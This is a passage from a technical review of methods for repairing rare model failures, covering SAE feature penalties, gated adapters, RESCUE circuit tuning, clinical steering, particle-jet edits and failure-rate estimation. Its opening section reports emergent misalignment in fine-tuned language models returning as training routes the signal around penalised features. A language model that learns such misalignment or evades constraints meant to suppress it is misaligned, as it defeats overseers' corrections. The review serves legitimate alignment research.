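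The choice of features mattered. Penalising random features had little or no effect, and choosing features by the first step alone gave only part of the benefit. Shuffling the signs also weakened the method. These results are better evidence for causal selection than TaCT's, because in TaCT ranking features by activation difference did almost as well as the counterfactual test.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives: prompts that openly request the bad behaviour during training, steering during training, steering afterwards, and a penalty on any change in the model's output probabilities. BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment for a given loss on the narrow task. They didn't include concept ablation fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether it works better than BLOCK-EM.

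### Misalignment returns with longer training

All of those results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They considered three explanations.

The SAE's features might have changed meaning as the model changed, so the penalty no longer applied to the right thing. The researchers think this unlikely because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. That is weak evidence, since an SAE can reconstruct an activation accurately even if later layers have started to use its features differently.

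Misalignment also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after layer 20, so those layers didn't have to learn to produce it without the penalised features. They also ran the misaligned model and replaced its layer-20 activation with the base model's at every new token. This eliminated the misalignment without making the text incoherent, so the later layers weren't producing it alone.

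The remaining explanation, which they favour, is that the model learned to carry the same signal through features outside the penalised set, at layer 20 or earlier. They repeated the search on the model after misalignment had returned, and found new features at layer 20 that could steer it. Penalising both sets of features kept misalignment consistently lower during long training.

One would expect this from a penalty on 20 of more than 60,000 features. The narrow task rewards bad advice, the penalty blocks the easiest way to produce it, and with enough training the model learns another way. Penalizing more features blocks some of these alternatives, but each round needs a new search, and nobody can be sure of having found them all. Longer training can't get around a closed gate in this way, but a gate can't prevent emergent misalignment if it has to be open for the narrow task and the adapter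 learns something harmful from that task.

### A penalty for a rare failure

A similar penalty has reduced a failure that occurs in under 1% of responses, in which a multilingual language model slips into the wrong language partway through an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning does little about this because it trains the model on correct answers without explicitly discouraging the switch. In *Qwen-Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found features that are much stronger in one language than in all others. The Chinese feature's score rose steadily in the tokens before an unexpected switch to Chinese. Weakening that feature just before the switch made switching less common, while weakening an unrelated language feature had almost no effect.

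Their penalty applies to training text in every language except the one they want to avoid:

L_reduce = average of Σ_i max(0, f_i − α)

where f_i is a feature's score before the SAE replaces negative scores with zero, and α is the feature's average score in the language of the text. The table shows the percentage of responses that switched, for models trained on 210,000 examples. The middle column gives the better of two baselines, one of which uses reinforcement learning.

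| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Better baseline | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The penalty did best in every row, but on the larger model its lead for Chinese and Russian was small. Common-case performance did not clearly change. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's scores ranged from 2.4 points higher on one benchmark to 2.9 points lower on another. Deng and colleagues' description of this as maintaining or slightly improving the model's abilities is generous.

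The method doesn't need examples of the failure itself. The Chinese feature should be weak in English text, and the language of a text is easy to determine, so every English sentence in the training data can teach the model to keep the feature weak. Typhoon repair lacks this advantage because there is no comparable rule for how strong a cyclone feature should be.

### Producing rare failures on purpose

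Language models also occasionally repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit. To find the features involved, Deng and colleagues took a token from a repeated passage and compared feature strengths at its first and last appearances. Using the same token both times is a sensible control because it rules out features that merely detect particular words, like the "keys" feature in GPT-2. Strengthening the features they found made normal responses repetitive, and weakening them reduced the repetition in repetitive responses.

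A penalty wouldn't work here because it would also discourage correct repetition. The features that are active in endless loops are also active when, for example, a user asks the model to repeat a question or the model copies out the options in a multiple-choice test. A gate on these features would have the same problem, because it would also open on harmless copying.

Another approach uses SAE features to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning. It builds on DAPO, in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A rare failure hardly ever appears in these groups. If one response in 1,000 is an endless loop and each group has eight responses, only about one group in 125 contains a loop.

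Deng and colleagues therefore generate one response in each group while steering the repetition features upward. If the seven normal responses are all correct and score 1, and the steered one loops and scores 0, the average is 0.875. Dividing each response's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation gives +0.38 for each correct response and −2.65 for the loop. Without steering, all eight would score 1 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

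This reverses the usual role of steering. Deng and colleagues first tried, without success, to steer the model into producing better responses than it would write by itself. Strengthening a feature can't supply the several correct steps a hard problem needs, and it tends to make the writing less natural, which the model would then imitate. Neither problem applies to bad examples, because failures are easier to cause than successes and awkward writing does little harm in a response the model is learning to avoid.

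They tested the method on three Qwen3 models, using about 10,000 separate prompts to measure repetition. On all three, the rate of endless repetition fell faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning and ended far lower. They graph the rates but don't give exact figures. Benchmark results were mixed. The table shows how the method's scores differed from those of ordinary reinforcement learning, in points.

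| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.16 | −0.15 | +0.80 |
| Flores (translation) | +1.62 | +0.42 | −0.03 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | +0.94 | +1.12 | −0.32 |
| LogiQA (logic) | −1.24 | 0.00 | +0.37 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.32 | −1.46 | −1.04 |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | +5.88 | +1.44 | +4.76 |

Only mathematics improved consistently, possibly because long calculations give a model more chances to get stuck in a loop, though Deng and colleagues don't test this. All three models scored 0.7 to 2.1 points lower on IFEval, a test of instruction following, than they did before reinforcement learning. Some IFEval prompts ask the model to repeat the request before answering it, so the training may have discouraged some correct repetition too. But ordinary reinforcement learning also lowered this score on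 the two smaller models, and Deng and colleagues give no indication of how much any of these scores would vary between runs.

A weather model could use only part of this idea. Forecasts have a known correct answer, so training already penalises every bad typhoon forecast the model makes, and there is no need to produce bad ones deliberately. The problem is that the training data contains too few typhoons. Steering the cyclone feature in GraphCast produces stronger storms, but there is no record of what the weather would have done next, so these altered forecasts can't be used as training targets, whereas a deliberately bad response can be used as an example of what to avoid.

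### Filling gaps in the training data

Features can also show which kinds of example are missing from training data. Deng and colleagues looked for safety-related features that no example in a sample of safety training data activated. For each missing feature, they had a language model write requests based on the feature's label, along with suitable responses. They kept only the requests that activated the feature, to guard against misleading labels. The resulting examples covered 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of ordinary examples or of synthetic examples written without target features.

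They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus different sets of safety examples:

| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

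The model trained on 8,000 targeted examples came close to the overall accuracy of the one trained on 120,000 untargeted examples. The stated aim was to teach the model to refuse unusual harmful requests, but it answered slightly more harmful requests than the models trained on the other sets. Its entire gain in accuracy came from refusing fewer harmless requests. This improved performance in common cases, but a single accuracy figure can mislead because it combines both kinds of error. On general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the model scored better than the one trained on 8,000 real examples or within a point of it.

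### Selecting from existing data

Other methods use features to pick a smaller training set from existing data. They aim to improve performance on a whole task with less training, and are less suited to rare failures.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, look for features that are active on most examples of a task. They strengthen each one to see whether the model's answers improve, then use the best feature to score the training data and train on the top-scoring half. For mathematics on Gemma-2-2B, this gave 37.8% accuracy, compared with 32.2% when they trained on all the data. In the other eight combinations of model and task, the relative gain over training on all the data was between 0.2% and 3.4%. Their main results cover only the tasks they selected data for, so these results don't show how the training affected the models' other abilities.

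Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, go much further and keep only 100 examples. They rank features by

importance = μ‖**d**‖ / H

where μ is the feature's mean strength over the whole dataset, ‖**d**‖ is the length of its decoder direction and H measures how much its strength varies when it is active. They favour examples in which the top features are strong. Against two other selection methods, theirs came first on one pair of model and dataset and last on the other. Training on all the data still gave the best average on standard benchmarks in both cases. The four highest-ranked features were the same for both datasets, which suggests that they reflect instructions in general more than anything specific to either dataset.

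Both rankings are poorly suited to repairing a rare failure because they favor features that are active on many examples. Shi and colleagues discard any feature that is active on less than a set share of task examples, such as 80%. In Swift and Psounis's formula, a feature with a strength of 5 on 0.5% of examples has a mean of 0.025, while one with a strength of 1 on half of them has a mean of 0.5 and scores 20 times higher if the other terms are equal. Selecting data this way would tend to discard the few examples a repair needs. One could keep the scoring step and replace the ranking with features from a failure set, but this method could only select from existing examples.

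## When do SAE-guided repairs fail, and do other methods do better?

Two studies from 2026 tried to correct a language model's errors with SAE features and gained almost nothing. One used the features to filter a weight change, and the other changed feature strengths while the model ran. Neither study tested a gated adapter, which uses features only to decide where to act.

### Filtering a weight change through features

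In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer language model, with LoRA on 3,865 number theory problems to make it better at mathematics. They then subtracted the old weights from the new ones to get a task vector, ΔW. Any multiple of this vector, αΔW, can be added to any layers of the base model.

They used ready-made SAEs to choose which layers to change. For each feature, they divided its mean strength on number theory by its mean strength on other subjects, and they scored each layer by its highest ratio. Fourteen layers scored at least 4. They added either the raw ΔW or a filtered version to these layers. The filtered version kept only the part of ΔW along the decoder directions of number-theory features. The table shows accuracy in percent on seven subjects.

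| Subject | Base model | Raw ΔW, all 34 layers | Filtered ΔW, 14 layers | Raw ΔW, 14 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 29.6 | 30.0 | 33.9 | 39.4 |
| Counting and probability | 33.3 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 41.4 |
| Algebra | 61.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 67.0 |
| Geometry | 30.5 | 29.2 | 31.0 | 37.2 |
| Intermediate algebra | 16.6 | 16.3 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| Prealgebra | 62.9 | 61.4 | 63.5 | 69.6 |
| Precalculus | 20.5 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 20.5 |

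The raw weight change, ΔW, in 14 layers produced significant gains in five subjects, while the filtered change produced none. Measured by length, the filter kept only about 2.1% of ΔW, or 3.5% with an SAE sixteen times as large. Lei and colleagues call these percentages energy, but energy usually means squared length, and by that measure the filter kept about 0.04% and 0.12%.

### Why the filter removes nearly everything

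A feature direction **d** is a list of numbers, while a weight change ΔW is a matrix that turns one such list into another. For each feature, the published formula computes **d**ᵀΔW**d** / **d**ᵀ**d**, which measures only how much the weight change adds to the output along **d** in response to input along **d**.

Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, a number-theory feature has the direction (1, 0), and fine-tuning has learned a ΔW with the rows (0.1, 0) and (2, 0). When the feature has a strength of 1, ΔW adds (0.1, 2) to the layer's output. This addition depends entirely on the feature but points almost entirely in another direction. The filter keeps the 0.1 and discards the 2, which leaves 5% of the addition's length and almost none of its effect.

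A gated adapter doesn't have this problem. A gate on the same feature would open when the first number was high, and the adapter could then add (0.1, 2) or anything else that lowered the loss. Filtering only the input side would also have kept the whole change in this example, but Lei and colleagues don't report trying that.

They attribute the loss to a mismatch between the directions in which a model represents information and the weights that process it. The example shows that such a mismatch is possible, but the 97% figure is weak evidence for it. Their filter kept only three directions per layer, while Gemma's activations have about 2,500 dimensions, and almost any filter this narrow would discard most of the change. Three random directions would keep about √(3/2,500), or 3.5%, of the length of a typical change if the filter worked on one side, and far less if it worked on both.

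The comparison also confounds the edit's direction with its size. The best filtered edit (α = 0.70) was about 50 times smaller than the best raw edit (α = 0.80) and would have needed an α of about 38 to match it. The filtered edit still scored 4.3 points above the base model in number theory. The 5.5-point gap between the filtered and raw edits just misses significance by the test that Lei and colleagues use (z ≈ 1.9, threshold 1.96), though the gaps in four other subjects are significant.

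### Using an SAE only to choose layers

Lei and colleagues conclude that an SAE can show which layers to edit but shouldn't shape the edit itself. Restricting the layers clearly helped, since adding the weight change ΔW to all 34 gained nothing, while adding it to 14 gained almost 10 points in number theory.

It is less clear whether the SAE was needed to choose the layers. Lei and colleagues ran no control with randomly chosen layers, and a block of middle layers chosen by hand also produced a significant gain in number theory (z = 2.59, against 3.41 for the SAE's choice). The layer scores also don't predict importance well. When Lei and colleagues raised the cutoff from 4.0 to 4.5, they lost three layers that had barely qualified, and the gain was no longer significant (z = 0.73). When they instead removed layers 30 to 32, which include the highest-scoring layer, z fell only to 3.22.

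The researchers compared more than 30 configurations on the test questions. The best configuration's gain in number theory had a *p*-value of 0.0007, which a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would raise to 0.02. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for choosing layers this way comes from one model and one main subject. The effects were marginal when they aimed the method at counting and probability instead.

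### Steering features in a clinical task

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a model's internals could correct missed medical hazards. Of the 400 short patient cases it used, 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and 256 were harmless. One physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, detected 65 of the hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, a model built to route its predictions through 33,732 named concepts, detected 51.

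A linear classifier trained on Qwen's raw activations told hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The information appeared to be present in the activations, so the researchers tried four ways of getting the model to act on it:

1. In Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.
2. In Qwen, they trained an SAE at layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to their mean strength on detected hazards, or to twice that.
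3. They compared Qwen's activations on detected and missed hazards, found the largest difference at layer 22, and pushed the activation there towards its average on detected hazards.
4. They made the same kind of push at layer 23, where the classifier had done best. They call this direction a truthfulness separator vector.

The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many detected ones it lost. The Steerling figures cover only the cases the physician wrote.

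| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: set them to high but normal values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features, either strength | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Random SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22 push, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
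| Layer 22 push, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 push, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 push, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Layer 23 random push, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Layer 23 random push, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts in Steerling did no better than changing random ones. Strong pushes in Qwen helped, but the best still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. As part of the third method, Basu and colleagues also found that words such as "911" and "emergency" didn't come close to being the model's next word at any layer. On detected hazards, the average rank of these words at the last layer was 13,380 out of about 152,000.

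The SAE result is the most relevant to feature-guided repair, but it is hard to interpret. The edit changed no answers in any condition, and Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for it. But 14 decisions changed after a random push at layer 23, although some of those changes may have come from a switch between sampled and deterministic text generation. Their SAE method also replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, whose errors alone might have been expected to change a few answers. The complete lack of changes could mean that the edit was too small, or that it never reached the model.

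The SAE was also poor. It was trained on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, so changing 20 features was a small edit. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE trained on more text might isolate hazards better.

### How much did the model know?

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behavior. They calculate it by subtracting the share of hazards detected from the classifier's AUROC. These are different measures, and both figures need correcting.

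The share of hazards detected depends on a list of keywords. An answer counted as a detection if it contained a phrase such as "call your doctor", but the model often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. A refined list raised the share from 45% to 73% and cut the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39, so about half of the errors that the steering was supposed to correct were not errors. Basu and colleagues point out that they used the same original list before and after steering, but it still makes the correction rates hard to interpret.

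The AUROC is probably due partly to who wrote the cases. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that detected only whether the physician wrote a case would flag 92% of the hazards and 27% of the harmless cases, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual classifier reached 0.964 at the first layer measured, before most of the model's processing, so much of what it detected may have been vocabulary and style. Testing it on the physician's cases alone would help settle this.

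### How far do these results reach a gated adapter?

In both studies, features limited what the correction could do. Lei and colleagues restricted the change to a few feature directions, while Basu and colleagues moved features to values fixed in advance. A gated adapter learns its correction from examples and can apply it in any direction. Basu and colleagues say that training the weights may succeed where steering failed.

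The clinical results suggest that a gate could find the hazards Qwen missed. The AUROC of 0.982 is an average over all 144 hazards. If the classifier had separated the 65 detected hazards from harmless cases perfectly, its AUROC on the 79 missed ones would still be about 0.967. A gate based on that classifier could therefore open on most of the missed hazards. It might also open on hazards Qwen had detected, but that wouldn't matter, because the adapter could learn to leave those alone.

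This reply is limited because a gate needs a signal that is active on the failures, and Basu and colleagues don't report how strongly their SAE features activated on missed hazards in particular. If the signal mostly marks the physician's writing, the gate will open on nearly all of the physician-written half of the cases and miss hazards in the real messages, where Qwen overlooked 9 of 12. Training can't repair the cases the gate misses, because a closed gate also blocks learning.

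A good gate does not supply the correction either. The physician's 132 hazards fall into 18 categories, and Qwen missed 70 of the hazards, or about four per category on average. An adapter would have to learn how to handle each kind of hazard from those few cases, and it could easily memorise the cases instead.

The negative results matter more for TaCT's counterfactual test, which cannot rank features if adjusting them has no effect. The audit of multiple-choice questions by Nourbakhsh and colleagues likewise found that adjusting features that predicted errors rarely corrected those errors. If the test fails, one would have to choose features by activation difference, which did almost as well on typhoons, or let training set the gates, as DISeL does.

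### RESCUE: tuning a small part of the network

A repair can also be confined by choosing which weights may change. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, look for a circuit, meaning a small set of a model's components that together produce a behaviour, in this case a set of errors. They don't use an SAE. Their components are single rows of the weight matrices in each layer's feed-forward block, and switching off a row sets one number in that block's calculation to zero. The procedure has five steps:

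1. Collect questions that the model gets wrong, and have another language model correct each answer with as few changes as possible. Also collect questions that the model gets right.
2. With the weights frozen, learn which rows to switch off so that the corrected answers become more likely and the right answers stay likely.
3. Refine the choice by reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question with the chosen rows off, and the search favours choices that lead to correct answers and sound reasoning.
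4. Switch rows back on if the model does about as well with them.
5. Restore the remaining rows and fine-tune only those, using the corrected answers.

The third step is there because the second scores the model on prewritten answers. When a model writes its own answer, an early mistake can lead it away from the prewritten one, so a search that scores only prewritten answers may miss the rows where this happens.

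RESCUE was tested on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with mixed sets of errors in school mathematics and in medical questions. Each circuit contained about 1.4% to 1.5% of the eligible rows. In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy on the subject's public benchmark (GSM8K for mathematics, MedMCQA for medicine), and the second is average accuracy on eight other benchmarks.

| Model and errors | Base model | LoRA | RESCUE without steps 3 and 4 | RESCUE |
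|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 80, 66.63 | 88, 66.75 | 87, 65.00 | 91, 66.63 |
| Llama, mathematics | 73, 62.38 | 50, 56.63 | 73, 60.00 | 77, 61.25 |
| Qwen, medicine | 59, 66.63 | 60, 64.75 | not tested | 60, 66.75 |
| Llama, medicine | 59, 62.38 | 57, 58.88 | not tested | 59, 59.75 |

In every row, RESCUE matched or beat the other methods and the base model on the target benchmark. Liu and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, repaired models kept an average of 99.4% of the base model's score on the eight other benchmarks. That average covers 20 repairs, 14 of which dealt with a single type of mathematical mistake, the easiest case. Llama kept 98.2% after the mixed mathematics repair and 95.8% after the medical one with RESCUE, compared with 90.8% and 94.4% with LoRA. On Qwen's mathematics errors, LoRA kept slightly more than RESCUE.

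In the medical tests, Qwen and Llama seem to have overfit, learning the particular questions in the failure set but little else about medicine. This kind of overfitting makes rare failures hard to repair. RESCUE raised Qwen's accuracy on the failure set from 3% to 78.5% and Llama's from 0% to 81%, but these figures appear to include the examples used in training. On the public medical benchmark, Qwen gained one point and Llama gained none.

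The gain in mathematics is more convincing, though it may not come entirely from repairing mathematical errors. Training Qwen with RESCUE on medical questions alone raised its GSM8K score from 80% to 86%, more than half the gain from the mathematics repair. LoRA on the same medical data raised it to 85%. Both methods may have taught the model something general, such as how to lay out an answer.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the circuits depended on the wording of the problems. They found circuits for ten recurring mistakes, five in each model, then reworded the problems and switched off the same rows. Accuracy rose by an average of 46 points on Llama but only 15 on Qwen. Much of what the search had found in Qwen was specific to the original wording. When they searched again on the reworded problems for two of Qwen's mistakes, accuracy reached 95%, compared with 42% and 25% for the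 original circuits.

RESCUE's repair has no gate, so ordinary outputs may change, but the repaired model is no larger or slower than the base model.

### One flaw and three ways to remove it

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from particle physics. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026) studies OmniLearned, a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. With the model set to keep 80% of jets from W bosons, adding one faint photon with 0.1% of the jet's momentum cut the share kept to 54%, although such a photon should make almost no difference.

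The researchers traced the flaw to the training data. OmniLearned was trained on seven datasets, and one of them, JetClass-II, includes neutral particles too faint to appear in another, JetClass. A faint neutral particle therefore identifies a jet as coming from JetClass-II. When they added a photon below the JetClass threshold to a JetClass jet, the model assigned the jet to JetClass-II with a probability of 98.5%, and its classification of the jet became unreliable.

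In the smallest version of the model, three attention heads, the parts that decide which particles to draw information from, carried most of the effect. The researchers compared three repairs:

- **SAE edit.** They trained an SAE at the input to each of the three heads and found one feature in each that marked faint neutral particles. They then removed that feature's direction from the weights with which the head decides what to attend to.
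- **Fine-tuning.** They trained LoRA adapters with a loss that penalised any reaction to a faint particle, and also any change in the model's other responses.
- **Edits by language-model agents.** Claude Opus 5.5 inspected the weights and rewrote some of them, without gradients and with at most 50 queries to an evaluation tool.

The table compares the methods on jets that none of them had used. The third column shows the share of the model's original reaction to faint particles that remains after the repair. The fifth shows the model's response to real changes in a jet relative to its response before the repair, so 1 is ideal.

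| Model size | Repair | Flaw remaining | W jets kept with added photon | Response to real changes | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 79% | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Small | SAE edit | 0.11 | 78% | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Small | Agents | 0.05 | 79% | 1.01 | 10,122 |
| Medium | Fine-tuning | 0.03 | 80% | 0.95 | 354,640 |
| Medium | SAE edit | 0.35 | 77% | 0.95 | 4,094 |
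| Medium | Agents | 0.03 | 78% | 1.00 | 17,564 |
| Large | Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 80% | 0.98 | 1,593,568 |
| Large | SAE edit | 0.58 | 70% | 0.94 | 16,380 |
| Large | Agents | 0.04 | 79% | 0.99 | 41,994 |

The SAE edit changed the fewest parameters but always left more of the flaw than the other methods did. On the small model, it also weakened the response to real changes by 22%. Editing the weights without a gate likely caused this weakening, because removing a direction affects how the head treats every particle, not just the faint ones.

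These agents had an advantage over the other two methods because they could request the correct output on any jet. Other agents had only the information that faint neutral particles were the problem, which is closer to what the other two methods had. They left 0.14 of the flaw on the small model, 0.06 on the medium one and 0.18 on the large one, which was worse than fine-tuning at every size. Agents with identical instructions also produced very different edits, ranging from 142 to about 10,000 parameters on the small model.

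The simplest repair, deleting every neutral particle below the JetClass thresholds before the jet enters the network, worked better than all the others. It left 0.01 of the flaw and changed no weights. This kind of repair works only if someone has found the cause and can write it as a rule, which is rarely possible for a bad typhoon forecast.

A repair can also fix the outputs it trained on but leave the flaw elsewhere in the model. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a new module on the small model's internal activations to predict the mass of a jet. A faint photon shifted the module's prediction by 10.6 GeV before any repair, by 5.0 GeV after fine-tuning, and by 1.1 GeV after either the SAE edit or the agents' edit. On the medium model, two of the three agent edits repaired the classifier but left the flaw in the part of OmniLearned that generates new jets.

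### Localized and distributed failures

The SAE edit removed less of the flaw when the flaw was spread across more attention heads. In the small model, one head accounted for 58% of the reaction to a faint photon, and two others accounted for 19% and 17%. In the large model, the strongest head accounted for 25%, and five others accounted for 10% to 17% each. The SAE edit removed 89% of the flaw in the small model but only 42% in the large one, while fine-tuning removed at least 94% at every model size. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that localized failures are easier to repair than distributed ones.

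How concentrated a flaw is can't fully explain how well a repair works. In the medium model, a single head carried 65% of the reaction, yet the SAE edit left 0.35. Part of the rest ran through a head that didn't attend to the faint particle at all, and the researchers didn't edit that head.

RESCUE shows a similar pattern. Switching off the circuit for a single type of mistake involved at most 0.74% of the rows and raised accuracy to between 76% and 95%. The mixed mathematics errors required about twice as many rows or more, and accuracy reached only 50.5% on Qwen and 69% on Llama. But each single-mistake set consisted of 100 variations on one problem, which also made those sets easier.

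GraphCast's SAE had one fairly good feature for a cyclone's position but seemed to spread the cyclone's intensity over hundreds of features. Typhoon errors may therefore be partly localized and partly distributed, which favours using features to decide when a repair applies rather than editing them directly.

### Which comparisons are like for like?

The fairest comparison in these studies is between RESCUE and the version without steps 3 and 4. Both use the same errors, tests and final tuning, so the four-point gain on GSM8K in each model comes from RESCUE's better choice of rows. The comparison with LoRA is less fair, because RESCUE also uses questions that the model gets right and an outside judge of its reasoning. LoRA's fall from 73% to 50% on Llama also suggests that it was run with poor settings.

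The particle-physics methods were tested on the same flaw and the same jets but started with different information. In the clinical study, the SAE edit and the more successful push acted at different layers, on different token positions and with different strengths, so we can't conclude from the gap between them that SAE features were the problem. Scores can't be compared across the studies either, because they measure different things. RESCUE's 99.4% is an average over general benchmarks, and the particle-physics results include no equivalent measure.

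None of these studies included a gated adapter. OmniLearned would be a good place to test one because the flaw is known, three other repairs already exist for comparison, and the SAE features mark the flaw unusually well. With thresholds high enough to exclude every real JetClass neutral particle tested, the three features were active on 73%, 89% and 82% of the fainter neutral particles, while the best single neuron was active on 62%. An adapter gated by those features could be trained with the same loss as the fine-tuned model and scored on the same jets. If it removed as much of the flaw and kept the response to real changes closer to 1, that would be direct evidence that the gate helps.

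## How can one tell that a rare failure is fixed and nothing else is broken?

A repair has to make the failure rarer without changing how the model behaves on ordinary inputs. Both are hard to check, because it takes many trials to measure how often a rare failure happens, and the model's average performance on ordinary inputs can stay the same while it gets much worse on some of them.

### Zero failures is not a rate of zero

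If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time, and a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the 1-in-10,000 claim requires about 47,000 trials.

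Test runs without failures before and after a repair don't show that the repair helped. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 attempts, the model typically made no mistake either before or after fine-tuning. Both failure rates are then probably below 0.15%, but either could be the lower. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that fine-tuning had made the mistake rarer.

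Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than bounding it. The random error in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so estimating the rate to within about 20% requires observing 25 failures. If the model fails in 1 of every 10,000 trials, that takes about 250,000 trials.

Fewer trials are needed when one knows where failures can occur. If a failure can happen only in a situation that makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs, then a failure rate below 10% in that situation means a rate below 1 in 10,000 overall, and 29 trials of that situation without a failure are enough to show this.

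A gate reduces the number of trials needed to check for new damage in the same way. Suppose a language model's gate opens on 1% of prompts. On the other 99%, the repaired model is identical to the base model, so it can't have new failures there. To show that the repair causes new failures on fewer than 1 in 10,000 prompts overall, one has to show that it causes them on fewer than 1% of the prompts that open the gate, which takes about 300 trials without a new failure. The reduction is smaller for global weather maps, because a gate is probably open somewhere on most of them.

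### Estimating a rate too low to count

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, measures the failure in related models where it is common and extrapolates back. It builds these models by reversing what fine-tuning did. For each possible next token, given the text so far,

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_tuned) + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. Positive values go past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one.

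Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the base model picks the bad one 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 0.1%. Raising α by 1 multiplies the odds of the bad token by about 10, so its probability is 9% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

The method then has two steps:

1. Find a value of α where the failure is common but still well short of certain. This step needs no one to label outputs as failures, because it relies only on how far the model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. In the secret-token example it chose α = 4.5.
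2. Label a batch of outputs at that value. In the example, 124 of 1,024 were failures, or 12%. For each failure, calculate how quickly its probability changes with α. The average, *s*, is the slope of the log failure rate at that point, and following the slope back gives the estimate for the fine-tuned model, 0.12 × exp(−5.5s).

If the slope were 1.5, the estimate would be about 3 in 100,000. Because the extrapolation covers 5.5 units of α, a 10% error in that slope would change the estimate by a factor of 2.3.

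Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 failure-rate estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4. Each estimate used up to 1,024 labelled outputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones. In a related comparison of 49 rates, 1,024 direct trials would have produced no failures for 30 of them. All 41 checked cases had at least five failures in the direct count, so the accuracy of the estimates for rarer failures is unknown.

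ALE assumes, with no way to check, that the log failure rate follows a straight line all the way back. It also needs the full token probabilities of both models. The tests covered only Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

The failures that remain after a repair may also differ from the ones it suppressed. One task was to convert a file without running any code hidden in it. In the two most heavily fine-tuned models, every program counted as a failure used the safe loading function but didn't catch an error that the function raised. These programs failed the security test, but that didn't show they were unsafe. The rate ALE gave was close to the counted rate for one of these models but only 12% of it for the other.

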